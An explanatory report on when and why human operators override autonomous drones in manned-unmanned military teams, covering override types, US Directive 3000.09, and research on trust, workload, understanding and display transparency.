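# Human override of autonomous systems in manned-unmanned teaming: causes, effects and prediction

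## Manned-unmanned teams and the forms an override takes

Manned-unmanned teaming, also called crewed-uncrewed teaming, is the joint operation of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, usually by armed forces. An operator in an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a control station gives tasks to one or more uncrewed vehicles, and their onboard software works out much of the detail. The operator can usually still override the software. An override is when an operator stops, rejects, changes or replaces what an autonomous system is doing or proposes to do, without a request from the system. It can keep a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle, but it can also spoil a sound plan that the operator did not understand.

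### A fighter pilot with a tablet

The US Air Force wants its fighter pilots to direct collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with a fighter and carry extra sensors or weapons for it. A recent demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California showed how this might work. A pilot in the cockpit of an F-35 on the ground commanded an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered General Atomics drone standing in for a collaborative combat aircraft. The pilot used a tablet running Bashi, a control program from the company Autonodyne, to send commands to TacACE, the drone's onboard autonomy software. According to Airforce Technology, the flight lasted 3.5 hours, and the equipment included line-of-sight radio and a beyond-the-horizon link through satellites in low Earth orbit.

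According to a General Atomics press release, which AviationPros published as *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration*, the drone responded by carrying out tactical manoeuvres, adjusting its waypoints (the points on its route) and passing ADS-B tracks (the positions other aircraft broadcast) to the F-35. The pilot's orders were at the level of a task, and neither account mentions the pilot steering the drone by hand.

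Not every such order is an override. If the drone is circling and the pilot gives it a first waypoint, the pilot is assigning work. If TacACE is already following a route and the pilot moves a waypoint because the route looks wrong, that is an override, although the tap on the tablet is the same. The published accounts do not distinguish between these cases, and they give no response times. Both accounts rest largely on what the companies said about a test of their own products, with a pilot who did not have to fly a fighter at the same time. The demonstration is good evidence that a pilot can reach a drone's autonomy software from a cockpit, but it does not show how pilots use that access when their workload is high. The Air Force plans more flights, and later exercises are to include the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, both from the collaborative combat aircraft programme itself.

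### Control by consent and control by exception

Under control by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval before acting. Under control by exception, the system acts unless the operator stops it. People who write about weapons often describe a similar distinction as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop".

The same machine can be controlled by consent or by exception. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can complete its whole mission while the operator supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the drone identifies a possible target and the operator then decides whether to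 engage or abort. The drones are technically capable of running by exception, but they reportedly run by consent because their makers and users chose to run them that way.

Under management by consent, the typical override is a refusal. It counts as an override even though the system requested approval, because the operator rejected what the system proposed. A requested takeover, in which the software cannot handle the situation and prompts the operator to fly, is not an override. Under management by exception, any intervention is an override, and the operator has to start it without a prompt.

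Management by consent and management by exception differ most when the operator does nothing. If a pilot is too busy to respond or the radio has failed, the system does not act under consent but goes ahead under exception, even though the pilot has made no decision.

Consent also takes more attention as the team grows. If each drone makes one proposal every 30 seconds, a pilot with four drones has seven and a half seconds to answer each one while also flying a fighter. This workload gives designers a reason to favour exception, and American doctrine may be moving in the same direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates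 them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the passage is better read as a plan than as a description of weapons in use.

### Four forms, and the time each one leaves

An override works only if it arrives in time. Let W be the time between the moment when a sign of trouble first exists at the vehicle and the last moment when a command can still change what the vehicle does. The override succeeds if

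d₁ + n + c + a + d₂ < W

where d₁ is the delay before the information reaches the operator, n the time to notice it, c the time to decide, a the time to enter the command, and d₂ the delay before the command reaches the vehicle. A drone flying at 200 metres per second over a link with half a second of delay each way has moved 100 metres before the pilot sees its position, and it covers another 100 metres while the pilot's command is on the way. Training and better displays can shorten n, c and a. They do nothing for the link.

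A veto rejects a proposed action before the vehicle carries it out. Under consent, the proposal is easy to notice because it stays on the display. Deciding is harder, because the operator has to compare the proposal with information the software may not have, such as where friendly troops have moved, and then press a button to refuse. Pure consent sets no time limit, though the target may drive away while the operator decides. On a slow link, the proposal may be out of date before anyone reads it. If the link fails, no approval can arrive, so a system that follows the consent rule does not act. Under exception, the operator must veto the action before a countdown set by the designers ends, and a lost link has the same effect as approval.

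An operator can override a vehicle by changing its task or route, as the F-35 pilot could by moving waypoints. The operator has to notice without prompting that the drone is heading somewhere it should not, and must also think of a better task or route. The change has to arrive before the vehicle reaches the point where the old and new routes separate, which could be minutes away for a transit and a second or two for a turn already under way. If the command is late, the new waypoint may lie behind the aircraft. If the link fails, the vehicle follows rules that its designers wrote beforehand, which may include finding its own way. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's signal, according to Just Security. After such a loss, the operator can only guess where the vehicle is from the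 last route on the screen.

A takeover, in which the operator controls the vehicle directly, is the most demanding form of override. Before making a useful input, the operator needs to know the vehicle's speed, height and attitude, and have some sense of what lies around it. Getting this information adds to c while the vehicle keeps moving. The link delay then applies to every correction, so an operator who reacts to an old picture can easily overcorrect. If the link drops during the takeover, nobody has control until the onboard software resumes. The vehicle's design also determines when a takeover is no longer possible. Operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that can loiter before it strikes, for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive, when its guidance could keep pursuing the selected target even without a data link.

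An abort stops an action without replacing it with another. This is a simpler decision than choosing a new route, because the operator only has to judge that the action must not continue. But the reason to abort often appears late, for instance when a civilian car drives into the target area, and an abort is impossible once the weapon can no longer turn away or disarm. An abort sent one second before that point fails if the link takes two seconds to deliver it. The vehicle also needs a safe way to stop. A ground robot can stand still, but an aircraft has to circle, return to base or land. The operator cannot abort without a link, and some weapons are designed to work without one. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. If that description is right, the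 last chance to override it is before launch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on stopping armed systems is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its main rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the appropriate level. In 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations said the standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Exercising judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not necessarily controlling it manually, and people can make many of these decisions before launch.

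The 2023 text sets more definite requirements for stopping a system. The Department must design AI capabilities so that it can disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily. If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the Department must retest the safety features.

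It is less clear how much of this amounts to a right of override for the person on the spot. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an AI policy database entry whose summary still awaits a second editor's check, describes a requirement that humans be able to intervene when a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways. The clause on disengaging and deactivating does not specify who must hold that power or how quickly it must work. A weapon that ends its own engagement at the edge of its permitted area meets a safety requirement without an operator overriding it. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not govern a pilot's power to reroute a drone that only carries cameras.

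The directive may have changed since. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to have been made public by early October. One may still exist, since the Pentagon approved its April targeting doctrine without public disclosure. The law requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. Outsiders would have trouble judging the effect of a new text in any case, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the current one to particular weapons,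 according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to what an override needs. A drone that executes every abort command but does not display what it is about to do meets only the second half of the definition.

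### Right and wrong overrides

A pilot who can override a drone may still misjudge when to do so. Suppose a drone on patrol proposes to leave its route and follow a moving vehicle. The pilot can allow this or stop it, and either choice may be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | The system's action was wrong | The system's action was right |
|---|---|---|
| The operator overrides | Correct override | Needless override |
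| The operator leaves the system in control | Missed override | Correct reliance |

Holding the drone back is a correct override if the vehicle is a decoy that would lead it into range of an air-defence battery, and a needless one if the vehicle is the launcher that the patrol was looking for. Letting the drone go is a missed override in the first case and correct reliance in the second. The pilot has to choose without knowing which case applies. Even a correct override can leave the team worse off, because the pilot may replace a wrong action with a worse one.

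A missed override is also usually easier to discover than a needless one, because the drone is lost or hits the wrong thing. After a needless override, the drone turns back, and often nobody learns what the vehicle was. If the pilot sent a command in time but the link delivered it too late, the case should be recorded separately, since the pilot judged correctly and the equipment failed.

An operator with good judgment can still make mostly needless overrides if the system is seldom wrong. Suppose the system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and the operator stops 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. The operator then makes 40 correct overrides and 95 needless ones, so only about 30 percent of the overrides are correct, and 10 wrong proposals still go through. Someone who knew only the total of 135 overrides could not tell how many were needless or how many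 wrong proposals the operator missed.

### Trust and reliance

Operators may override a machine for reasons other than distrust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of how researchers measure trust, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the system in control or following its proposal. The review uses a model from research on organisations in which trust is one of six components. A person's general readiness to trust and their view of the other party's trustworthiness come before trust. Perceived risk also affects whether the person acts on that trust, and the outcome then influences later trust. Researchers try to measure trust with questionnaires and physiological measures,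 but they can observe reliance directly.

Whether a pilot overrides a drone does not always reflect how much the pilot trusts it. A pilot may distrust a drone but leave it alone because a missile warning has just gone off, or trust it fully but override it because headquarters has passed on information that the drone's software cannot get. Control arrangements that require the pilot's consent can also make the log ambiguous, because a pilot who trusts the drone but is too busy to answer looks much like one who refuses to rely on it.

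Kohn and colleagues warn that trust that does not match a system's ability can lead to misuse or disuse. Here, that would mean relying on the drone when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. In the table's terms, too much trust should produce missed overrides, and too little should produce needless ones. But a missed or needless override does not prove that the operator's trust was mismatched. An operator whose trust matches the drone's ability will still make both errors, because some of the drone's mistakes look sensible on the display and some of its best decisions look strange.

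## Why operators step in or hold back

Distrust gives a pilot a reason to override a drone only if the pilot expects to do better. The main account of overriding is therefore based on both operators' trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job themselves. They tend to take manual control when their self-confidence is higher than their trust, and to leave the system running when it is lower.

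### Trust minus self-confidence

The account is based largely on experiments John Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill microbes. Operators could leave parts of the process to three automatic controllers or enter the commands by hand, so switching to manual control amounted to a takeover. Faults appeared over repeated trials, and Lee and Moray compared operators' use of the controllers with the operators' ratings of their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

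Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four of these experiments. In the first, trust changed gradually, and both brief and continuous faults affected it over several trials. The second added ratings of self-confidence. A time-series model that combined these with trust ratings and each operator's standing preference accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The third experiment repeated this result with different faults and showed that the standing preferences matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators checked the automation more often when they did not trust it.

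A simplified model of this kind is

Aₜ = φAₜ₋₁ + β(Tₜ − Cₜ) + b + eₜ

where Aₜ is the share of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control, T is trust, C is self-confidence, b is the operator's standing preference and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient φ measures how far past use carries over. Suppose φ is 0.7, and an operator who used automatic control 80 percent of the time loses so much trust that use would eventually settle at 20 percent. In the next trial the operator still uses it 62 percent of the time, and in the one after that 49 percent. Habit and personal preference both help such a model fit the data, so Lee's high percentages do not measure the influence of trust alone.

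Operators can badly misjudge their own ability. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* describes an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. An operator with this overconfidence will override too often even if they judge the machine accurately.

In a more recent and much larger test, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), 155 undergraduates ran a simulated warehouse. They matched package codes on one half of the screen while a truck filled up on the other, and they had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An optional alert, correct 86 percent of the time, signaled when to dispatch it. After trying the job with and without the alert, students chose whether to use it, once for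 an easy version of the matching task and once for a hard one. Those who declined it both times trusted it less and had more confidence in themselves than the other students did, as the account predicts. But Patton asked about trust after the choice, to avoid prompting students to think about it beforehand, so some may have rated the alert to fit their decision. The study also measured only whether students declined an alert, which is a milder act than taking over a moving vehicle.

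The comparison applies most directly to takeovers. A pilot only has to believe that a strike should not happen to veto it, even if they don't feel able to fly the drone. Someone with little skill at flying drones might therefore veto often but seldom take over.

### Reluctance to give control back

Operators in the pasteurisation plant were slow to give up manual control once they had it. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulation. Operators switched to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance spoiled their manual control. They stayed in manual even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Switching to automatic took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command, so the effort of switching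 does not explain their behaviour.

In a drone team, a correct takeover could become a needless one if a pilot takes over because the route planner has failed, then keeps flying by hand after the planner recovers. Lee and See offer a plausible reason. An operator who is running a pump manually cannot watch the automatic controller run it, and so gets no evidence that the controller is working again. The operator therefore continues to distrust the controller and keeps running the pump by hand.

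Later work suggests that people are reluctant to change modes in general. Patton cites research by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which people who could choose among several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. Training may reduce this reluctance. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers did.

The finding that operators prefer manual control is less secure. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, using undergraduates and a different simulated pasteurisation plant. Unlike the original participants, theirs used automatic control more than manual. People who have grown up with automation may be more inclined to use it, but one replication cannot establish the reason.

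### Trust after a failure

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tracked drivers' trust through a failure and the recovery from it. Forty drivers with little or no experience of automated driving watched YouTube while a simulated car steered and kept its speed. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes. In the last drive, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked drivers over an intercom to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

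Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 20 drivers with early failures, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it later recovered fully. These drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then returned to the video. The results for this drive cover trust and gaze but not the number of takeovers, so they show how one likely cause of overriding changes, but not how overriding itself does.

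The drivers regained trust faster and more completely than the pasteurisation operators, whose trust did not fully return when the automation improved. This may be because a car that drives correctly after a swerve gives the driver new evidence every second, whereas an operator in manual control gets none. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation describes how trust rises and falls. In each interval, trust changes by a fixed fraction of the gap between its current level and the level that the machine's present performance would support, so most of the change comes early.

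Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A drone that always drifts left in a crosswind may therefore provoke fewer overrides than one that occasionally makes a small, unexplained turn.

### Risk

Ebinger and colleagues used the first two drives to compare low and high risk. The low-risk drive had sunny weather and a highly reliable system. In the high-risk drive there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went. (They all received the full amount afterwards.)

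| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Takeovers rose by two per drive in the high-risk drive, but the higher stakes may not be the reason. The car also behaved worse in that drive, and takeovers at two of the four swerves would account for the whole increase. All the drivers did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this order works against their result, because trust usually grows with practice. That seems right about practice, but it does not separate the effect of the rain from the effects of the swerves or the money.

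The researchers conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. That is fair for attention, since drivers should watch the road in heavy rain, but it is less clear for takeovers. The slight swerves were not dangerous in themselves, and some of the extra takeovers may have been needless. Earlier results on risk also conflict. Ebinger and colleagues cite one study in which people followed navigation advice just as much when the situation was riskier. Danger to the pilot may even make takeovers rarer, for example when a missile warning leaves the pilot no attention for a drone they distrust.

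### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse can also mean never switching the system on, as when some paper mill workers rejected automatic controllers.

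Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse and blame designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If one object in a hundred is a threat, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones will produce about five false alarms for every real threat. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, which Lee and See describe, people took longer to respond to warnings when some of them were false. The effect disappeared when people heard a rumour that understated the false alarm rate.

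Missed events have a different effect from false alarms. Dixon and colleagues (2007), whose experiment Patton summarises, found that people working with an aid that missed many targets looked over at its task more often when it gave no alert, because they no longer took its silence to mean that no target was present. Pilots can therefore be expected to veto more proposals, including good ones, from a drone that keeps flagging decoys, and to step in unprompted more often when a drone has flown past several launchers. Dixon and colleagues measured glances rather than interventions, so it is an inference that more checking leads to more overriding.

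### Workload and the number of vehicles

Busy operators tend to override less, mainly because they notice fewer problems. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures. In another, by Thackray and Touchstone, people with nothing else to do caught almost every failure. According to Lee and See, follow-up experiments with experienced pilots and with rare failures gave the same result, so inexperience and an unrealistic number of failures probably don't explain it. Handing the monitoring task back to operators for a while may be a partial remedy. In a later flight simulation, participants became substantially better at detecting failures after the system did this for 10 minutes.

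Adding vehicles increases the workload, but how much depends largely on the display. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested five experienced operators of military drones in a simulated control room. Each operator first supervised five aircraft by comparing on-screen readings with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Checking each aircraft took five minutes, and operators needed three minutes on average to notice that one had left its planned route. When the researchers showed all five aircraft on the screen together and marked abnormal readings, a check took two minutes and operators spotted most faults within seconds. Doubling the number of aircraft to 10 did not change these times. But operators still took as long as before to notice an aircraft leaving its route, because the new markings did little to help with this.

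Across their studies, Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 uncrewed aircraft with moderate automation, but can manage the missions and payloads of only three. In this study they examined health monitoring and did not measure overriding. But an operator who takes three minutes to notice a wrong route cannot correct it during that time, so a larger team with a poor display should lead to fewer overrides and more cases where the operator misses a needed one. The limits of 15 and three are rough guides for this kind of control room because there were only five participants, and a fighter pilot would probably reach them sooner while also flying an aircraft.

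### Time pressure and responsibility

There is less direct experimental evidence on time pressure. Lee and See treat it as a constraint that can stop operators from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but not have time to switch it on. The same should apply to overrides, so time pressure should reduce overriding under control by exception. The driving simulator gives a small example of lost time. Drivers who wanted to react to a swerve also had to pause their video by hand, and Ebinger and colleagues observed that this complicated the response, though they did not measure the delay. Some researchers conclude that automation should have final authority in time-critical situations, which would remove the override.

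Feeling responsible for the result probably makes operators more likely to override. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a pasteurisation plant in which they could delegate control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Among people who thought they had a human colleague, those who believed they appeared less trustworthy delegated more. That belief made no difference among people working with the machine, whose decisions followed trust more closely. The researchers suggest that people see responsibility as shared when they work with a person and as entirely their own when they work with a machine.

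If responsibility affects the decision to step in, a pilot who expects to answer for a drone's mistake has more reason to do so than one who has handed the job to a wingman. But the experiment did not vary responsibility directly, and the explanation came after the results. Lee and See cite other work consistent with this explanation, which found that people reject help from automated aids more often than help from human ones, even though they say they prefer automated aids.

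### Differences between people

Operators with more experience of automation seem to override it less. Riley compared students with pilots and found that the students had more confidence in themselves, trusted the automation less and gave it fewer tasks. Lee and See report that the suggested reason was the pilots' greater familiarity with automation, though pilots and students differ in many other ways. Since much of the laboratory evidence comes from students, it may exaggerate how often trained aircrew would reject a drone's proposals.

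Small differences in trust can also grow. Suppose two pilots trust a drone almost equally at first, but only one trusts it enough to let it choose its own route. That pilot sees the drone do well and trusts it more. The other flies the route manually, learns nothing about the drone and may come to trust it even less. Lee and See use this feedback to explain why operators can end up relying almost entirely on automation or on manual control. An operator's habits may therefore reflect how the first few missions went as much as any lasting trait.

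### When trust does not explain the override

People who trust a system more rely on it only slightly more on average, which suggests that trust is not the main cause of overriding. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and reliance from published experiments and got 0.15, so differences in trust account for only about 2 percent of the differences in reliance between people. The values ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024) also found a low average correlation in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. The three correlations Patton lists for the 18 people in one of Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments are all slightly negative.

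This is compatible with Lee's time-series results, because Lee modelled how each operator's choices changed from trial to trial, while the correlations compare different operators. An operator may override a drone more after losing trust in it, yet still less than a colleague who trusts it but likes to fly. A trust questionnaire before a mission is therefore a poor way to predict which pilot will intervene most. A drop in a pilot's trust during the mission should be a better sign that the pilot will intervene.

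Workload can affect reliance on automation independently of trust. Patton cites four studies in which people relied more on automation as the task became harder, and she describes this as happening regardless of trust. Operators who can no longer keep up have little choice but to let the system run. Two other studies suggest the opposite effect. Workload can also change how closely people monitor automation in ways that trust does not explain. Zhang and Yang found that people looked less at an automated task when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. In an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under higher workload trusted the automation less but also watched it less, whereas lower trust alone would be expected to make them watch it more. An operator in this state could miss an error they expect.

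In Patton's warehouse experiment, students who had first done the job by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with it, yet the gap between trust and self-confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. They may have learned how useful the alert was by struggling with the truck without it. The effect of order was only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone bases training on it.

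Making the task harder had no such effect in that experiment. The harder matching task lowered students' accuracy from 93 to 81 percent, but about the same share of them chose the alert, 60 percent in one condition and 55 in the other. Their self-confidence hardly changed either. In Patton's later experiments, where participants had to detect hostile ships, their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. When she changed how difficult the task seemed without changing its real difficulty, perceived workload influenced their choices, as did changes in trust relative to self-confidence. This suggests that how overloaded a pilot feels while supervising drones may predict overrides better than the number of aircraft on the screen.

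## Overriding a system one does not understand

An operator who cannot see why a drone is doing something can still judge the action by comparing it with what they would have done. If the two differ, the operator suspects a mistake and may override the drone; otherwise, they let it continue. Operators can catch many real errors this way without understanding the software, but they also come to suspect sound actions when the drone has information they lack.

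### A drone turns off its route

Suppose an operator in a helicopter has sent a drone along a valley to look at a bridge. The planned route is straight, but after 10 kilometres the drone turns 30 degrees to the right. Its receiver has detected an air-defence radar near the bridge, so its route planner is taking it behind a ridge. The drone sends the operator its position and video but not its radar detections, so the operator's map shows the turn but not the radar.

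A drone may turn off its route to avoid a radar that is not on the operator's map. The operator, going by the map, would have flown straight on, so the turn looks like an error. Ordering the drone back to its route would be a needless override and would bring it into the radar's view. But a faulty compass could have caused the same turn, in which case the same order would be correct. The operator cannot tell from the map which of these has happened.

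Waiting might show whether the drone is using the ridge for cover or has a faulty compass. In the first case it will probably straighten out behind the ridge, and in the second it may keep going. But at 60 metres per second, the drone gets 30 metres further from its route every second, so after 20 seconds it is 600 metres away. If a faulty compass is taking it towards a hillside, the operator may have only those 20 seconds to override it.

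Operators who judge a drone by their own choices also cannot catch mistakes they would have made themselves. If the receiver breaks and the drone never detects the radar, it flies straight on, as the operator would have done, so the operator sees no reason to intervene.

A simple calculation shows how often a surprised operator is right. Let e be the share of the drone's actions that are wrong, s the share of wrong actions that differ from the operator's own choice, and u the share of right actions that differ from it. If the operator overrides every action that differs, the share of overrides that are correct is

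es / (es + (1 − e)u)

Suppose a drone makes 1,000 route decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the operator overrides every decision that seems surprising. The operator is surprised by half of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones. That produces 10 correct overrides and 49 needless ones, so only 17 percent of the overrides are correct, and the other 10 errors go unnoticed. Now suppose better software cuts the errors from 20 to 5, but the operator understands the drone no better than before. About 50 right decisions are still surprising, but only two or three wrong ones are, so fewer than 5 percent of the overrides are correct. As the drone becomes more reliable, a decision that surprises the operator is therefore less likely to be a mistake.

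Operators do not override every action that surprises them, because they also weigh their trust in the drone against their confidence in themselves. But operators who rely on surprise can make fewer needless overrides without missing more errors only if sound actions surprise them less. For that, they need to know the drone better or see the reasons for its actions.

### Mental models and mode confusion

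A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. If a drone leaves its planned route, an operator who thinks it only follows waypoints will assume a fault, while one who knows it also avoids radars will wonder whether it has detected a radar, and may check other sensors before overriding it.

An operator's mental model of a drone should include the situations in which the drone fails, but it does not have to include the details of the software. An operator who knows that the receiver sometimes mistakes a weather radar for a military one has good reason to override a detour around a weather station. An operator who knows only that the drone avoids radars would accept the detour. Better understanding can therefore lead to more overrides in some situations, even if it reduces them overall.

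An operator with a good mental model of a system can still be wrong about which mode it is in, an error called mode confusion. A drone might have one mode that keeps it on its route whatever happens and another that takes it around threats. An operator who understands both will still misread a turn around a threat if they think the drone is in the route-keeping mode. Such mistakes are more likely when the software changes modes on its own, or when the only sign of the change is a small label on a crowded screen.

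Mode confusion can be especially dangerous when a drone switches between control by consent and control by exception. A pilot who thinks the drone needs approval may leave a proposed strike on the screen while thinking it over. If the drone has switched to control by exception, it will attack when the countdown ends. A pilot may also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good proposal, expecting the drone to go ahead when it is waiting for an answer.

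An override can also fail because of mode confusion. In the route-keeping mode, moving a waypoint redirects the drone. In the threat-avoiding mode, the drone may finish its detour before heading for the new waypoint. A pilot who sees no response may conclude the software has failed and take manual control. Training can correct a poor mental model, but even a well-trained pilot needs a display that clearly shows the current mode.

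### Rail signallers who understood their automation

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) provides field evidence from the British railways that understanding affects overriding. The study observed 21 signallers in four control centres, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late, but it does not show which route it will set next. Signallers who expect a bad decision can set the route themselves before the system does, or disable the automation on one section of track. They often make these small overrides but seldom turn the whole system off.

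The researchers recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked the signallers how far they agreed with 19 statements about the system. Signallers spent an average of 9 percent of their time intervening, with a range of 1 to 19 percent. This share differed considerably even between people who worked at the same desk at the same time of day with almost identical traffic. One signaller, observed twice at the same desk, intervened far more on one day than on the other, although trains reportedly ran smoothly on both.

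The researchers ranked signallers against others at the same workstation, to allow for differences between workstations, and compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable, were more inclined to rely on it and trusted it more overall. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought the system was, although laboratory studies had found competence to be the main influence on trust.

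The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. With 19 statements and the usual 5 percent threshold, about one difference should appear by chance, and Balfe and colleagues found seven. However, the seven are not independent, since someone who agrees with one favourable statement will tend to agree with others.

The direction of causation is harder to establish. Good understanding may lead signallers to intervene less, but frequent intervention could also cause poor understanding, because a signaller who always sets the route first never finds out what the system would have done. Similarly, the pasteurisation operators learned nothing about a controller while they ran the pump by hand. The questionnaire also measured how well signallers felt they understood the system, without testing whether they were right.

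Balfe and colleagues seem too harsh in treating the interventions as disuse of the automation, because they did not judge whether each one was needed. The signallers all agreed that the system did well in normal conditions but rated it poorly in disruption, so some who stepped in may have understood its limits well. The setting resembles a drone team in that an experienced person supervises many vehicles at once. But a signaller can usually hold a train at a red signal while deciding what to do, and a pilot cannot do the same with an aircraft.

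### Experiments with transparent displays

If operators override sound actions because they cannot see the system's reasons, showing them the reasons should reduce these overrides. In a typical experiment, software recommends which of several uncrewed vehicles to use, and some of its recommendations are wrong. Researchers can measure correct acceptance (the share of right recommendations that participants accept) separately from correct rejection (the share of wrong ones that they veto). A good explanation should raise correct acceptance without lowering correct rejection.

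Many of the displays follow a three-level model of transparency that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Displays at the first level show what the system is doing or plans to do. The second level adds the reasons for those actions or plans, and the third adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had each participant use three displays with different levels of transparency. Participants gave orders to several kinds of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan as the best and another as second best. A participant who chose the second plan was rejecting the agent's recommendation. Participants performed better with more transparency, without taking longer to respond or reporting more workload.

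*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports that the participants also trusted the agent more, but only when the display included the agent's uncertainty. Other experiments in the review gave different results. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when participants saw the agent's reasons, and adding uncertainty made no further difference.

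van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. In one, greater transparency raised both correct acceptance and correct rejection, and a similar experiment also found more correct responses. Workload rose in only two of the 17. In one of those, participants had more text to read. But 12 of the experiments used people with no expertise in the task, mostly students and local residents, so trained crews may respond differently.

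Some participants in the review supervised uncrewed aircraft and steered them by hand around hazards, which is closer to a takeover than approving a plan is. They were more aware of the situation and reported less workload when the display showed where an aircraft had been and where it was about to go. Some evidence suggests they also started evasive manoeuvres sooner. If the map showed the planned detour, even as just a line, the operator of the drone in the valley would know that the turn was deliberate, though not why the drone had made it.

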